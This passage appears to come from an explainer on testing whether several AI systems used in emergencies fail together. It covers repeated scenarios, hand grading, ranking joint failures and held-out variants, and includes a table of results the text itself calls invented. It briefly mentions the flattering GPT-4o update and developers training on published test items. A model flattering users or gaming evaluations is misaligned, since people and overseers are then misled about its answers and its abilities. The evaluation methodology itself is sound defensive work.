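
The test should include every system that people would use in the emergency, and its backups. Each should have its normal instructions, tools and network connection, since any of these could be the shared cause of a failure. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the testers should repeat every scenario, perhaps 20 times.

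Before the test, testers should write down what counts as a failure, and they should grade the results by hand or with fixed rules. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. Such a judge would tend to miss the errors this test is meant to find. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

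The testers would then rank the scenarios by how often all the systems fail together. These results are invented.

| Scenario | System A fails | System B fails | Backup fails | Average | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map service missing | 60% | 20% | 15% | 32% | 2% |
| False reports of a burst dam | 30% | 25% | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Surge of identical requests | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

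The missing maps cause the highest average failure rate, but that scenario is the least dangerous of the three if people can switch to another system. The false reports are the most dangerous. In the surge, the systems always fail together, which suggests that the cause is a shared service, such as a network provider.

A search program could then look for worse versions of the top scenarios, as in adaptive stress testing. Its reward would increase with each additional system that failed.

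Some of the highest-ranked scenarios will be there by luck. If testers run 1,000 scenarios once each on three systems that each fail independently 10% of the time, all three systems will fail on one scenario, on average, by chance. The testers should therefore write new variants of each top scenario, with different places, wording and sources, and run those too. If a scenario ranked high only by luck, the three systems would almost never fail together on its variants, so failing together on 12 of 20 would show that they share a real weakness.

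Developers shouldn't see these variants in advance, because they could train their models on them, much as banks can adjust to a published stress test.

The testers should also look for what the joint failures have in common. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of what four language models know about 300 writing systems, shows a simple way to do this. It lists all 172 questions that every model got wrong, separates false claims that a script has a feature from failures to recognise one, and checks which features appear unusually often. In a crisis test, the same kind of list might show that the systems believe any report that several sources repeat, even if the sources all copied it from one another. The testers could then write scenarios about false product recalls or bank closures to see whether the weakness extends beyond burst dams.
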